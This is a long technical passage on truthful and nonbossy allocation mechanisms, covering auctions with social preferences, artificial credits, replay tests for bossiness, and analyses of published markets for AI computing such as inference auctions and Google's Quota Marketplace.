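Fairness becomes much harder to achieve when each agent can receive several different machines. In *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024) prove that, if agents have strict preferences over sets of objects, the only truthful, nonbossy and neutral rules are quota serial dictatorships. A rule is neutral if renaming the objects doesn't affect the result. In a quota serial dictatorship, agents choose in a fixed order, and each takes its favourite set of objects up to a quota fixed in advance. The theorem holds even if the rule may leave objects unallocated.

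Without nonbossiness, the rule could use the first agent's ranking to determine what the other agents receive within their quotas. This would be truthful, since the other agents' reports have no effect and the first agent still chooses its own objects.

Babaioff and Manaker Morag illustrate the unfairness with 1,000 objects and five agents. If the last agent values only five of the objects and each of the four agents before it has a quota of at least two, those four may take all five. When every object must be allocated, the only quotas that guarantee the last agent one of those five are one object for each of the first four agents and 996 for the last. But if all the objects are equally good, this division gives the last agent far too much.

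The resulting allocation can also be inefficient. Suppose one agent picks a single object and a second gets the other two. The first values the three objects at 11, 10 and 10, and the second values them at 10, 1 and 1. The first picks the object it values at 11, which leaves the second with 2. If they swapped allocations, both would gain, with the first getting 20 and the second 10. A quota serial dictatorship can be efficient only if no agent except the first to choose has a quota above one.

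Taking turns seems fairer than letting each agent pick its whole quota at once. In *Who Picks First?*, Chernulich and Yenmez (2026) study such procedures, often called drafts, and ask whether they are envy-free up to one object. This means that if one agent prefers another's set of objects to its own, removing some single object from the other's set would end that preference. Suppose two agents both rank four machines in the order a, b, c, d, and each gets two. If the first agent takes a and b, the second may prefer even b alone to c and d together. If they alternate, the first gets a and c and the second gets b and d, so removing a is enough to end the second agent's envy.

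Alternating isn't truthful, though. Suppose agent 1 ranks the machines a, b, c, d and picks first, while agent 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. If both pick honestly, agent 1 gets a and c. But agent 1 can get a and b by taking b first, waiting for agent 2 to take c, and then taking a, which agent 2 ranks last. Chernulich and Yenmez note that Harvard Business School students extensively manipulated a course draft of this kind, and that this did them material harm overall.

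If at least two agents receive more than one object, no quota serial dictatorship is envy-free up to one object. Chernulich and Yenmez prove that with two agents and at least four objects, no neutral rule that allocates every object can be both envy-free up to one object and truthful, even if truthfulness is weakened to forbid only lies that bring an agent a clearly better set of objects.

Operators can compensate agents with smaller quotas by letting them choose first. If three agents share seven machines, the two with quotas of two can each take two machines before the agent with a quota of three takes the rest. The rule remains truthful and nonbossy, but the agent that chooses first may still take the two best machines.

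Giving up neutrality can solve the problem in small cases. With four machines and two agents, the operator can divide the machines into two pairs beforehand. Agent 1 chooses from one pair, agent 2 chooses from the other, and each also gets the machine the other leaves behind. Each agent makes only one choice, so it has no reason to lie. Neither would envy the other's share without the machine the other chose. The rule is also nonbossy, because with two agents and every machine allocated, changing one agent's machines always changes the other's. But the result now depends on how the operator pairs the machines. If the two best machines are in the same pair, each agent gets one, but if they are in different pairs, one agent may get both.

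## Secondary preferences with real weight, and agents that do not mind paying

Theorem 1 assumes that agents never give up anything of their own to affect others and always prefer a lower payment to a higher one. Paes Leme and colleagues describe this as the case where concern for others shrinks towards zero, and note that research on larger concerns uses quite different methods. An agent with a small but real concern for others violates the first assumption, and an agent spending credits it has no other use for violates the second.

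### Influence at cost c

Suppose a seller offers a slot at a price of 5, first to A, who values it at 5.10, and then, if A refuses, to B, who values it at 9. If A buys, it gains 0.10 and B gets nothing. If A refuses, it gives up the 0.10 and B gains 4. An agent that adds a fraction w of B's gain to its own will refuse if 4w is more than 0.10, which means any w above 0.025. A then has a reason to misreport even though the rule is truthful and nonbossy.

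We can measure this by defining an agent's influence at cost c as the largest change, up or down, that it can make to another agent's utility while giving up at most c of its own. In the example, A's influence is zero at any cost below 0.10 and 4 at any cost of 0.10 or more. In the second-price auction where the slot is worth 10 to A and 7 to B, B's influence at cost 0 is 7, because B can cut A's price from 7 to 0. A truthful rule is welfare nonbossy exactly when every agent's influence at cost 0 is zero, whatever the agents' values. The measure also indicates how small a bribe could be. With the posted price, B could get A to refuse by paying it 0.11.

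Posted prices still work fairly well. If A's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, it falls within 0.10 of the price only 2% of the time, and otherwise affecting B costs A more than 0.10. In the second-price auction, a losing bidder that knows the winning bid can always change the price. When a kind A refuses at the posted price, the slot goes to someone who values it more and the seller still gets 5, whereas a kind losing bidder in the second-price auction helps the winner entirely at the seller's expense. Spite does more harm under posted prices. If A values the slot at 4.90 and buys it to keep it from B, A loses 0.10 and wastes 4.10 of value.

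### What the randomised repair achieves

We can measure influence the same way when a seller repairs a bossy auction by occasionally making a random offer instead. Suppose the seller runs the second-price auction with probability 0.99. Otherwise, it picks A or B at random, draws a price between 0 and 10, and sells to that agent if the agent bids at least that much.

B has a 0.005 chance of getting the random offer. If it bids b instead of its true value of 7, it misses the purchases at prices between b and 7. The price falls in this range with probability (7 − b)/10, and B would have gained (7 − b)/2 on average from buying. Its expected loss is therefore

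0.005 × (7 − b)/10 × (7 − b)/2 = 0.00025(7 − b)².

If A bids 10 and B lowers its bid from 7 to b, A saves an expected 0.99(7 − b). By bidding 0, B loses about 0.012 and saves A about 6.9.

An agent with weight w on A's gain chooses the shortfall x = 7 − b that maximises 0.99wx − 0.00025x², which is x = 1980w. With a weight of 0.001, B shades its bid by 1.98 and bids 5.02, giving up about 0.001 to save A about 1.96. At a weight of 0.0036, B bids 0. If B is spiteful, with a weight of −0.001, it bids 8.98 and costs A about 1.96.

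| Cost c | B's influence, second-price auction | B's influence, repaired auction | A's influence, posted price of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 7 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 7 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 6.26 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 6.93 | 4 |

The repaired auction and the posted price are both nonbossy, but B's influence over A in the repaired auction rises steeply once B will accept even a small loss. B's loss from a lie grows with the square of the lie's size, while the effect on A grows in proportion to the size, so B loses almost nothing by telling a small lie. Nonbossiness is a yes-or-no property, so knowing that a rule is nonbossy tells us little about how much influence an agent can gain by accepting a small loss.

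These figures assume that B knows what A will bid. If B knows only that A's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, then A's bid acts as a random price for B every time, instead of once in 200 times. In an ordinary second-price auction, B would bid 6.997 with a weight of 0.001, and 6.67 even with a weight of 0.1. B's ignorance of A's bid therefore protects the seller far better than the repair does. But a broker for both clients would know A's bid, and so would software agents that share information.

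### Strong truthfulness

In *Approaching Utopia* (2018), Fiat, Karlin and colleagues studied how much a rule can make agents lose by lying. They call a rule m-strongly truthful if an agent with value v that reports r instead always loses at least ½m(v − r)². For one agent and one item, with values between L and H, they prove that the largest possible m is 1/(H − L), and that a price drawn uniformly from this range achieves it. Roughly, m can't exceed the slowest rate at which the agent's chance of getting the item rises with its report. That chance can rise by at most 1 over the whole range, so spreading the rise evenly gives the largest m. If values have no upper limit, no positive m is possible.

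The random offer in the repaired auction is therefore already the strongest of its kind. With a range of 10, m is 0.1, and B loses 2.45 by reporting 0 instead of 7 whenever the seller makes B the random offer.

Fiat and colleagues apply the same repair to VCG payments with n agents whose values lie between 0 and 1. With probability δ, the seller makes a random offer to one of the agents. Each agent's total utility is its own plus a weighted sum of the others', with each weight between −γ and γ. They show that, whatever the others do, an agent does better by bidding its true value than by bidding more than 4(1 − δ)n²γ/δ away from it. They assume only that agents avoid bids that are always worse than honest ones, and they don't predict exact bids.

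This gives a guarantee for each agent's primary utility. It is at least 1 − δ times what the agent would get under VCG if everyone were honest, minus a margin ε, provided that

γ < εδ / (8(1 − δ)²n³).

The condition requires γ to be very small. With a 1% chance of a random offer and a margin of 0.01, γ must be below about 1.6 millionths for two agents and about 13 billionths for ten. Fiat and colleagues motivate their auction with agents who would lose at most 5 cents to raise another's payment by a dollar, which corresponds to a γ of 0.05. At that γ, the theorem would require random offers about 84% of the time, even with two agents and a margin of 0.1. Fiat and colleagues acknowledge that the weights have to be extremely small, and leave open whether another rule could work with larger ones.

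The theorem has to cover the worst case, and its bound on the size of a lie is eight times the 1.98 in the example above. But by the exact calculation, the seller would still have to make random offers two-thirds of the time to keep B's bid within 1 of its true value when B has a weight of 0.1. If both values are uniform, a random offer achieves half of efficient welfare, so the combined rule achieves about two-thirds of efficient welfare even with honest bids. Posted prices achieve 93.8% in the same setting, and a weight of 0.1 can change an agent's decision only if the agent's value is within 1 of its price.

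### Insuring the other bidders

Another approach is to make each bidder's utility independent of what the others do. *An Externality-Robust Auction* (Bartling and Netzer, 2014) starts from a first-price auction and gives every bidder, winner or loser, a bonus that depends only on that bidder's own bid.

For two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 10, the right bonus for a bid of b is b²/20. If A bids honestly and B's value is 7, B wins with probability b/10 and then gains 7 − b. With the bonus, its expected utility is

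(b/10)(7 − b) + b²/20 = 0.7b − b²/20,

which is highest at b = 7. If A's value is 10 and it bids 10, it gets a bonus of 5. If it wins, it pays exactly what the slot is worth to it and keeps the 5, and if it loses, it still keeps the 5. B therefore can't change A's utility at any cost, and has no reason to misreport however much weight it puts on that utility. This wouldn't stop an agent that cared about who got the slot, rather than about A's overall gain.

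Bartling and Netzer compare this with a second-price auction in which two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2. If both values are equally likely and both bidders bid honestly, each expects to gain 1/4. A bidder that always bids 1 halves its own expected gain to 1/8 and doubles its rival's to 1/2. A bidder that always bids 2 also expects 1/8, but reduces its rival's expected gain to zero. In the new auction, these strategies reduce the bidder's own expected gain by the same amount, but the rival still expects 1/4.

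In Zurich, 272 people each played 24 rounds of one of the two auctions, with a value drawn from 1 to 100 in each round. Some played against another person. Others played against a computer that replayed bids from earlier sessions, so overbidding could not hurt anyone.

| | Second-price auction | Externality-robust auction |
|---|---|---|
| Average bid minus value, against a person | 5.1 | −0.4 |
| Average bid minus value, against the computer | 1.9 | 0.1 |
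| Item went to the bidder with the higher value | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| Average revenue | 38.04 | 34.04 |

The results fit the theory well. In the second-price auction, about three-fifths of the overbidding disappeared when there was nobody to hurt. Spite can't explain the remaining 1.9 points. In the new auction, the type of opponent made no significant difference. Bids varied more in this auction, which Bartling and Netzer think may be because it has no dominant strategy. Honest bids would have earned the second-price seller about 33.8 on average, so spite increased the seller's revenue. A seller would be more worried about bidders who own shares in each other, since they have reason to bid too low.

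Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, ran a similar comparison for trade between two parties. Under a rule optimal for selfish traders, a substantial minority departed from the behaviour the rule was designed to produce. Bartling and Netzer report no such systematic departures under a rule that protected each trader from the other's choices.

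In the bonus auction, the seller has to know how bidders' values are distributed, and honest bidding is best only if the other bidders are honest too. The bonuses can also add up to more than the winner pays. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a 90% chance of having a value of 1, a 5% chance of 2, and a 5% chance of 3. The bonus for bidding 3 is then 1.85, so if both bid 3, the seller collects 3 and pays out 3.70 in bonuses.

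Users who can enter several software agents could also exploit the bonuses. With three bidders and uniform values up to 10, the bonus for a bid of 10 is 3.33. A user who values the slot at 7 could enter two agents against one honest rival and have both bid 10. One of them wins and pays 10, but both collect the bonus, so the user nets 3.67. The user would have got 2.45 by entering one honest agent.

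### Credits with no other use

All these auctions rely on agents minding what they pay. Organisations often avoid charging money when they ration computing time among their own teams, and some systems use credits instead. Cai, Li and Wu (2026), in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, give two examples of currencies that are worthless outside the system. Business school students bid points for course places, and food banks bid "shares" for donated food in auctions run by Feeding America.

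Suppose A has 10 credits that expire tonight and no job to run. The seller offers it a slot for 5 credits before offering it to B, who values the slot at 9. A's utility is zero whether or not it buys, but if it buys the slot and leaves it idle, B loses the slot. As with unused capacity under max-min sharing, the rule still counts as nonbossy, but Theorem 1 doesn't protect B, because A is indifferent between the two results. A fixed preference for leaving the slot alone would restore the protection, but an agent with no use for either the slot or the credits may not have that preference.

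Welfare nonbossiness is the right test here because it compares utilities, and the posted price fails it. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) traces welfare nonbossiness to Ritz, who called it noncorruptibility in the 1980s. The name fits because an agent that can help another without losing anything itself should accept even a tiny bribe to do so.

Thomson distinguishes two versions of the condition. The stronger one applies whenever the agent's utility is unchanged according to at least one of its true and reported preferences, while the weaker one applies only if it is unchanged according to both. To get the slot, A has to report that it prefers having it, so its utility changes according to its reported preferences and the weaker version doesn't cover the problem. The stronger version does, because A is indifferent according to its true preferences.

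The problem comes from the worthless credits rather than the auction format, so no other way of selling a single slot for them would solve it. If some report by A can take the slot away from B, A can make that report at no cost when it has no use for the slot. The seller could prevent this only by ignoring what A reports about its needs.

The seller also learns very little from bids made in worthless credits. Cai and colleagues point out that with a single item and no real payments, all agents with a positive value for the item have the same preference, which is for a higher chance of getting it. An agent that values the item at 0.01 will spend as many credits on it as one that values it at 100.

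With several items, credits spent on one can't be spent on another. Cai and colleagues study a rule under which each agent divides a budget of credits among the items and wins each item with a probability proportional to the credits it puts on it. Suppose A and B have 10 credits each, A wants only item x, and B puts 5 credits on x and 5 on y. If A puts all its credits on x, it has a 2/3 chance of getting x. Moving one credit to y to block B lowers that chance to 9/14. But if A wants neither item, it can put all 10 credits on y and reduce B's chance of getting y from 1 to 1/3 without lowering its own chance of getting anything it wants.

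Using real money doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, because an agent may have no more reason to save money than to save expiring credits. If a user tells an AI agent to finish a job for at most 20, and the agent has no other reason to save, it is indifferent among all payments up to 20.

### Carrying credits over

If credits remain valid in later rounds, an agent that expects to need slots later loses something by spending them to block others. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, study such a system, using the example of laboratories sharing a computing cluster. Each laboratory starts with credits in proportion to its fair share of the cluster, and the highest bidder in each round pays its bid.

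Suppose A and B have 50 credits each for 100 rounds, and B has an urgent job in a random half of them. B bids 1.5 credits in each of those rounds, so it can afford 33 wins. To block B, A has to bid slightly more, so its credits run out after about 33 wins. If A can't tell when B has an urgent job, about half of those wins are wasted in rounds B didn't want. B then loses about 17 of its 50 urgent rounds and wins the other 33. If A could see B's job queue, it could block B in 33 urgent rounds, leaving it only 17.

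Lin and colleagues prove that an agent can secure about 59% of its ideal utility, whatever its fair share, even if all the others cooperate against it. Ideal utility is the most that the agent could get on average if it were limited to its fair share of the rounds. The agent bids only in the rounds when it values the slot most, and draws each bid at random between 0 and about 2.41 credits, because rivals could narrowly outbid a fixed amount. No system of this kind can guarantee everyone more than about 63%. The result assumes many rounds and values that are private and independent from one round to the next.

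This limits the harm an agent can do, but some agents still lose nothing by blocking others. An agent with no future jobs of its own can spend all its credits on blocking, and in a system with a final round, any agent can do so with leftover credits near the end. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) describes systems that keep the total number of credits constant, in some cases by redistributing each round's payments among the users. If B gets part of what A pays to block it, B can bid more later, but A still loses nothing if it never needs its credits.

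An agent can also do a lot of damage by holding a slot for a long time. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) studies an auction with minimum prices for holding a resource over several rounds. These prices make long holds use up an agent's credits faster, although the credits still have no value in themselves.

### Charging for idle quota

An operator could instead charge agents for capacity they reserve but don't use. The charge has to be in something the agent wants to keep, such as money or priority for its later jobs, rather than in worthless credits. If B would lose 9 and A puts a weight of −0.05 on B's utility, a charge of more than 0.45 is enough to deter A. If A has to pay the full price of 5 in real money for a slot it has no use for, it loses 5 by blocking B. B loses only the 4 it would have gained by buying at that price, so A would have to put a weight of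 more than 1.25 on harming B for blocking to be worthwhile.

A can evade a charge on idle capacity by running pointless jobs. Charging for all reserved capacity prevents this, but also penalises agents that reserve capacity for jobs they may not run. To influence an AI agent, the charge also has to affect what the agent is trying to achieve. A user who sets only a spending limit could tell the agent to return whatever it doesn't need, and judge it partly on how much it returns.

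## Testing published compute and inference markets

An operator that logs every round of its market can test for bossiness by rerunning a past round with one agent's report changed. The rule is bossy if this changes another agent's result but not the result of the agent whose report was changed.

### The replay test

1. Rerun a logged round with the reports that the agents actually made, and check that the results match the log. If the rule draws lots, reuse the same draws.
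2. Choose one agent and replace its report with another that it could have made. Leave all the other reports as they were.
3. Rerun the round. Keep the change only if the agent gets the same allocation and pays the same charge as before.
4. For each change kept, compare every other agent's allocation and charge with the original.
5. Record the largest effect on any one agent and the total effect on all of them.

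A single effect at step 4 proves that the rule is bossy. Suppose the operator tests the second-price auction in which A bids 10 and B bids 7, replacing B's bid with random draws between 0 and 20. About half the draws are below 10. In those trials B still gets nothing and pays nothing, but A's price changes in almost all of them. Sequential posted prices would pass every trial, since Paes Leme and colleagues prove that they are nonbossy.

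The test compares only allocations and charges, so the operator doesn't need to know the agents' true values. Truthfulness is harder to test because whether a misreport benefits an agent depends on that agent's true value. The operator would also need true values to estimate influence at cost c from the changes discarded at step 3.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* describes a bossy agent as one with more power over others than over itself, which suggests a quick check. Under a nonbossy rule, each result an agent can get for itself comes with exactly one result for the others. So if an agent's possible reports lead to more different results for the others than for itself, the rule must be bossy. For example, with bids in whole cents, B has a thousand losing bids, from 0 to 9.99, which all give B the same result but give A a thousand different prices.

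### What random trials can miss

Suppose the operator draws changes at random, keeps 3,000 of them at step 3 and finds no violation. If 0.1% of such changes were violations, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so the operator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. The 3,000 changes should come from many rounds, because trials on the same round tend to give similar results.

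A low rate in random tests is not very reassuring if agents choose their reports deliberately. Suppose each agent has 10,000 possible reports in every round, and one of them affects somebody else without making the agent worse off. The rate is then 0.01%, and 3,000 random trials would miss that report about three times out of four, but an agent that knows which report it is can use it in every round.

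*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) studies how to test whether a rule is truthful when the tester can submit bids and see the results but can't inspect the rule. With n bidders, about n/ε trials (ignoring logarithmic factors) are enough to distinguish a truthful rule from one whose results would have to change for at least a fraction ε of all bid combinations to make it truthful. For 20 bidders and a fraction of 1%, this is around 2,000 trials. Finding a single violation can take around 2ⁿ trials, which is about a million for 20 bidders even if each has only two possible bids. Nonbossiness is no easier to establish this way, because a rule might overcharge one agent at just one combination of reports.

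The fraction also doesn't measure how much the violations matter. Milionis and Pires point out that a rule can be far from truthful by their measure even if no bidder gains much by lying, and close to truthful even if some bidder gains a lot. Step 5 therefore records the size of each effect.

The operator therefore also needs to search for harmful reports. Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions already use similar searches to test truthfulness. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) looks for the misreport that gains a bidder the most, holding the rival bids at their true values. It starts from 20 different misreports, improves each one in 200 small steps and repeats the whole search three times. But *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) warns that when a search misses the best misreport, a rule can look much closer to truthful than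 it is.

A search for bossiness has to maximise an agent's effect on the others while holding that agent's own result fixed. If the operator knows the payment formula, it can often test only the lowest and highest bids that leave the agent's own result unchanged. For B in the second-price auction, these are 0 and 9.99.

### Truthfulness tests in advertising auctions

Online advertising has produced most of the published tests of real auctions. They ask whether bidders can gain by misreporting.

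An advertiser often sees only whether its own ad appeared and what it paid. In *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019) designed a way for such bidders to test whether they could gain by misreporting their value. The bidder bids its true value in one group of auctions and other amounts in the rest, then compares its average gains. An algorithm then concentrates on the alternative bids that look most profitable or that it has tried least often. The researchers checked the method on simulated auctions of a kind known to reward misreporting.

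A bidder can't detect bossiness this way, because that requires seeing what the other bidders get and pay. A broker with two clients could detect it by varying one client's losing bid and checking whether the other's price changes. Otherwise, only the operator or someone with access to its logs can run the test.

Bids can also affect later auctions. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) develops tests for whether a seller uses a buyer's bids to set that buyer's future reserve prices, and finds that many natural test designs are flawed. For example, a buyer might add the same amount to every bid and check whether reserve prices rise, but this can lower the seller's best reserve price. Suppose a lone buyer bids 2 in half the auctions and 5 in the other half. A reserve of 5 earns the seller 2.50 on average and a reserve of 2 earns 2, so 5 is better. If the buyer adds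 2 to every bid, a reserve of 4 earns 4 and a reserve of 7 earns 3.50. The best reserve falls to 4, so the buyer would draw the wrong conclusion.

The same problem affects the replay test. If B's losing bid today raises the reserve price that A faces tomorrow, replaying only today's auction won't reveal this effect. The operator has to replay a series of rounds, using each round to set the prices for the next.

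*Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) finds unpredictable biases in ordinary live A/B tests of second-price advertising markets, where some users or advertisers get a new version of the system and the rest keep the old one. Advertisers in both groups compete for the same space, and their behaviour depends on what the other group faces. A replay avoids this interference by holding all other bids fixed, so it can't show how other bidders would respond.

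*On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) contains the published test closest to a replay for nonbossiness. In its system, a model first selects which ads may enter the auction. The test takes 1,000 logged auctions, multiplies one ad's bid by each of ten factors between 0.2 and 2, and reruns the selection to check that a higher bid never makes the ad lose its place. Failures were rare enough for the paper to count them per 100,000 tests. An operator could adapt this to test nonbossiness by also running the auction stage and checking whether other ads' results changed when the ad's own result stayed the same. No published work appears to test a live market for nonbossiness.

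Some published descriptions of markets for AI computing are detailed enough to work out how those markets would perform. Language models do not choose the bids in any of the three auctions below.

| Market | What it allocates | Status | Who or what places the bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price service tiers | faster replies from a model | in use at most major providers | no bids; the customer picks a tier |
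| Inference auction | faster replies from a model | research system | users, or an algorithm working to a user's budget |
| IEMAS | access to models run by different providers | proposal, tested in simulations | a proxy, from predicted quality and delay |
| Quota Marketplace | chips for training models | in use at Google | software, from each team's job queue and settings |

### Fixed-price service tiers

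*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most major model providers sell priority in tiers, typically two or three. When traffic is heavy, requests in the more expensive tiers go first. A customer's report is its choice of tier. The tiers pass the test because each has its own fixed price, so a customer who switches tiers to speed up or delay other customers' requests also changes its own bill.

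But they are not truthful in the strict sense, because the value of a tier depends on who else buys it. Suppose the faster tier costs 1 extra, and skipping the queue is worth 3 to a user. If the other users are all waiting in the standard tier, the user gains 2 by upgrading. If nobody else is waiting, or if everyone else has upgraded too, the user may pay 1 for nothing. The user has to predict what the others will do, much like a bidder in a first-price auction.

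A customer with no deadline can also slow others down by sending a large job at a busy time instead of at night, for the same price. The rule still counts as nonbossy, because the customer's own job finishes at a different time, but it fails welfare nonbossiness if the customer doesn't care when the job finishes.

### The inference auction

Harris and colleagues propose replacing the tiers with an auction, arguing that two or three prices can't reflect how much users differ in their tolerance for delay. The provider collects waiting requests into batches and orders each batch by the users' bids. A request's priority is the fraction of the other requests in the batch that come after it, so the first request has a priority of 1 and the last has 0. A bid is the amount it would be worth to the user to move the request from last place to first, and moving it half as far is worth half as much.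 The provider charges users VCG payments.

Suppose three users send one request each and bid 9, 6 and 3. Their priorities are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the first user had bid nothing, the other two would have had priorities of 1 and 0.5, worth a total of 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 to them. They get 0.5 and 0, worth 3, so the first user pays the difference, 4.5. The second user delays only the third, by half the length of the queue, and pays 1.5. The third pays nothing.

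| Third user's bid | First user pays | Second user pays | Third user pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (honest) | 4.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 5.90 | 5.95 | 2.95 | 0 |

The third user has no reason to bid more than 6, because it would then pay 3 for a higher priority worth only 1.5 to it. The auction is truthful but also bossy, since the third user stays last and pays nothing in all three rows.

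In the auction for a single slot, only a losing bidder could change another user's payment without changing its own outcome. Here, the second user can too. Any bid between 3 and 9 keeps it in second place at a price of 1.50, but raising that bid from 3 to 9 raises the first user's payment from 3 to 6. In general, when each user sends one request, each pays the sum of the bids ranked below it, divided by the number of other requests, so everyone except the first user can change what somebody else pays.

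In a batch of 1,024 requests from different users, the last user adds about 0.001 to each of the other bills for every 1 it adds to its bid, and the provider's revenue still rises by the full 1. An agent that wants to hurt one particular rival can therefore achieve very little in a large batch, but an agent that cares about the provider's revenue or about users in general has as much influence as before. If all the users divided their bids by ten, the order would stay the same and everyone's bill would fall by 90%. Harris and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future research.

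The actual auction must also account for the model's cache. When several requests begin with the same text, a server can process that text once and reuse the result if it handles the requests one after another. The auction therefore keeps such requests together and orders the groups by average bid. Suppose requests a and b begin with the same text and have bids of 9 and 2, while request c has a bid of 4. The average bid for a and b is 5.50, so the order is a, b, c. The user who sent a pays 4, and the other two pay nothing. If c's user raises its bid to 5.40, the order stays the same and c's user still pays nothing, but a's user now pays 5.40 and b's user pays 0.90.

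Ignoring ties, a user with a single request can't change the order of the other requests without changing the priority of its own. Raising the bid can only move that request, or a group containing it, ahead of others, and its priority rises with each request it passes. The auction is therefore bossy only in what people pay.

Payments can affect the order of later batches, though. Harris and colleagues also designed an autobidder, an algorithm that multiplies all of a user's values by a common factor to keep spending close to a target. If the user pays more than the target in one batch, the autobidder lowers the factor for the next. Suppose the first user's target is 4.50 per batch, and the third user keeps bidding 5.90. With a step size of 0.1, the first user's bid falls from 9 to 7.86 after one batch and to 5.70 after four, which is no longer enough for first place. If the third user then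 lowers its own bid in time to stay last, it pushes the first user down the queue at no cost to itself.

In experiments on a single server, the auction raised the total value to users by 12–18.6% compared with an order that ignored bids, when users' values were independent, without slowing the server down. These results support the claims about speed and efficiency, but they don't show how real users or their agents would bid, because the researchers drew the values at random and had every user bid honestly.

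### IEMAS

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which clients' requests go to language-model agents run by independent providers. A proxy predicts the quality, delay and cost of each possible match, and picks the matches with the highest total value minus cost. Each client pays the cost of serving its own request plus the loss it imposes on the other clients.

Although the paper calls this a double auction, it tests only the clients' side for truthfulness. It assumes that providers report their costs honestly because the proxy can calculate those costs from the number of tokens processed and the price per token. If providers could overstate those prices, they would have an incentive to. Suppose two providers can each serve one request, at costs of 2 and 6, and two clients value the service at 10 and 7. Both clients are served, and the second provider receives 6. If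 it claimed a cost of 6.90, it would still serve a client and receive 6.90.

For clients, the payment rule is as bossy as the second-price auction. When two clients compete for a single provider, the loser's bid sets what the winner pays, unless that bid is below the provider's cost.

A client may not be able to choose its bid, however, because the proxy calculates its valuation as δ × quality − (1 − δ) × delay, where δ is the weight the client puts on quality. If the client reports δ, it still has some influence. Suppose the proxy predicts a quality of 0.8 and a delay of 0.3 for the losing client, and the cost of service is 0.1. If the client reports a δ of 1, 0.5 or 0, its valuation is 0.8, 0.25 or −0.3, and a winner with a valuation of 0.85 pays 0.8, 0.25 or 0.1. If the proxy estimates δ from the client's past behaviour instead, the client has nothing to report and the test doesn't apply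 in this form.

Liu and colleagues simulated 100 auction rounds with honest, aggressive, cautious and random bidders, and the honest bidders earned the most. Comparing bidders' own profits can't detect bossiness, because a losing bidder earns zero whichever losing bid it makes.

### Google's Quota Marketplace

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that Google uses to divide several hundred thousand chips among teams that train machine-learning models. The market has thousands of daily users and sets new prices about once a minute. It replaces negotiations held every three or six months. Renato Paes Leme is also a co-author of the nonbossiness theorem.

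Teams pay in credits, which they receive as income from the administrators of their business unit's pool. Google gives each pool a market weight that fixes its total purchasing power, so if a pool issues twice as many credits, each credit is worth half as much. Business units pay real money for their market weight, but teams can't spend credits outside the market, so a team with more credits than it needs may not mind wasting them.

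Users submit jobs as before, and the jobs join their team's queue. An automated bidder works down the queue, estimates what each job will cost and decides how much the team should bid for each type of chip. Users can set a maximum price for a job, and teams can change the order of their queue. Most users keep the default settings.

Suppose teams B and C each want all 10 available chips and each bid 20 credits. The clearing price is 4 credits per chip, so each team gets 5. In general, a team that wants d chips and bids b credits gets the smaller of d and b/p, where p is the price.

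Sivan and colleagues compare two groups of chips of the same type, each numbering in the hundreds of thousands. Jobs occupied an average of 93% of the chips in the marketplace and 75% in a conventional pool with fixed allocations. Jobs with an official claim to their chips occupied about 87% of the marketplace and 42% of the pool, while low-priority jobs filling gaps occupied another 5.67% and 33.5%. Google didn't assign teams to the two systems at random, so differences between the teams may explain part of the difference in occupancy.

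#### One type of chip

For their theoretical results, Sivan and colleagues use a simpler model with one type of chip and no separate pools. In each round, a team reports how many chips it wants, the highest price it will accept and how many credits it is willing to spend. The clearing price is the highest price at which the teams still ask for all the chips, and each team pays this price for every chip it gets.

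This rule is nonbossy apart from ties. If a team gets chips, its payment divided by the number of chips is the clearing price. So if the team changes its report but keeps the same chips and payment, the price stays the same. The other teams' demands depend only on the price and their own reports, so they get and pay the same as before.

The case of a team that gets nothing needs a separate argument, because the team pays zero whatever the price is. If it asks for no chips at the clearing price, the other teams must be asking for all of them. The price is then the highest at which the others alone would take all the chips, and the team can't change it without getting some chips itself. Teams in this model can only buy, whereas in Thomson's example of a bossy market with a clearing price, a trader who kept what it had could still move the price because it would have sold at a higher one.

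The exception is a team whose maximum price equals the clearing price. If there are too few chips for everyone willing to pay that price, who gets them depends on how the rule breaks ties.

The rule is truthful only if no team can move the price. Suppose team A wants 6 of the 10 chips, values each at 6 credits and is willing to spend 30, while team B wants all 10 and will spend 20. The price is 5, and A gets 6 chips for 30 credits, a gain of 6. If A asks for only 5 chips, the price falls to 4. A then pays 20 credits for chips worth 30 to it, a gain of 10. Sivan and colleagues rule this out by assuming a market so large that no single team noticeably affects prices. They prove that, under this assumption and if teams predict prices correctly, the market is efficient and comes close to max-min fairness.

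#### What the deployed system adds

Pools may own some chips and buy more from a shared supply. A pool's internal price spreads the cost of the shared chips over all its chips. If it owns 40 and buys 60 at 5 credits each, its teams pay 3 credits per chip. The rule is still nonbossy, because a team that keeps the same chips and the same charge leaves its pool's price unchanged, so the other teams in the pool want as many chips as before. The pool then buys the same number of shared chips, so the price of shared chips stays the same and teams in other pools are unaffected.

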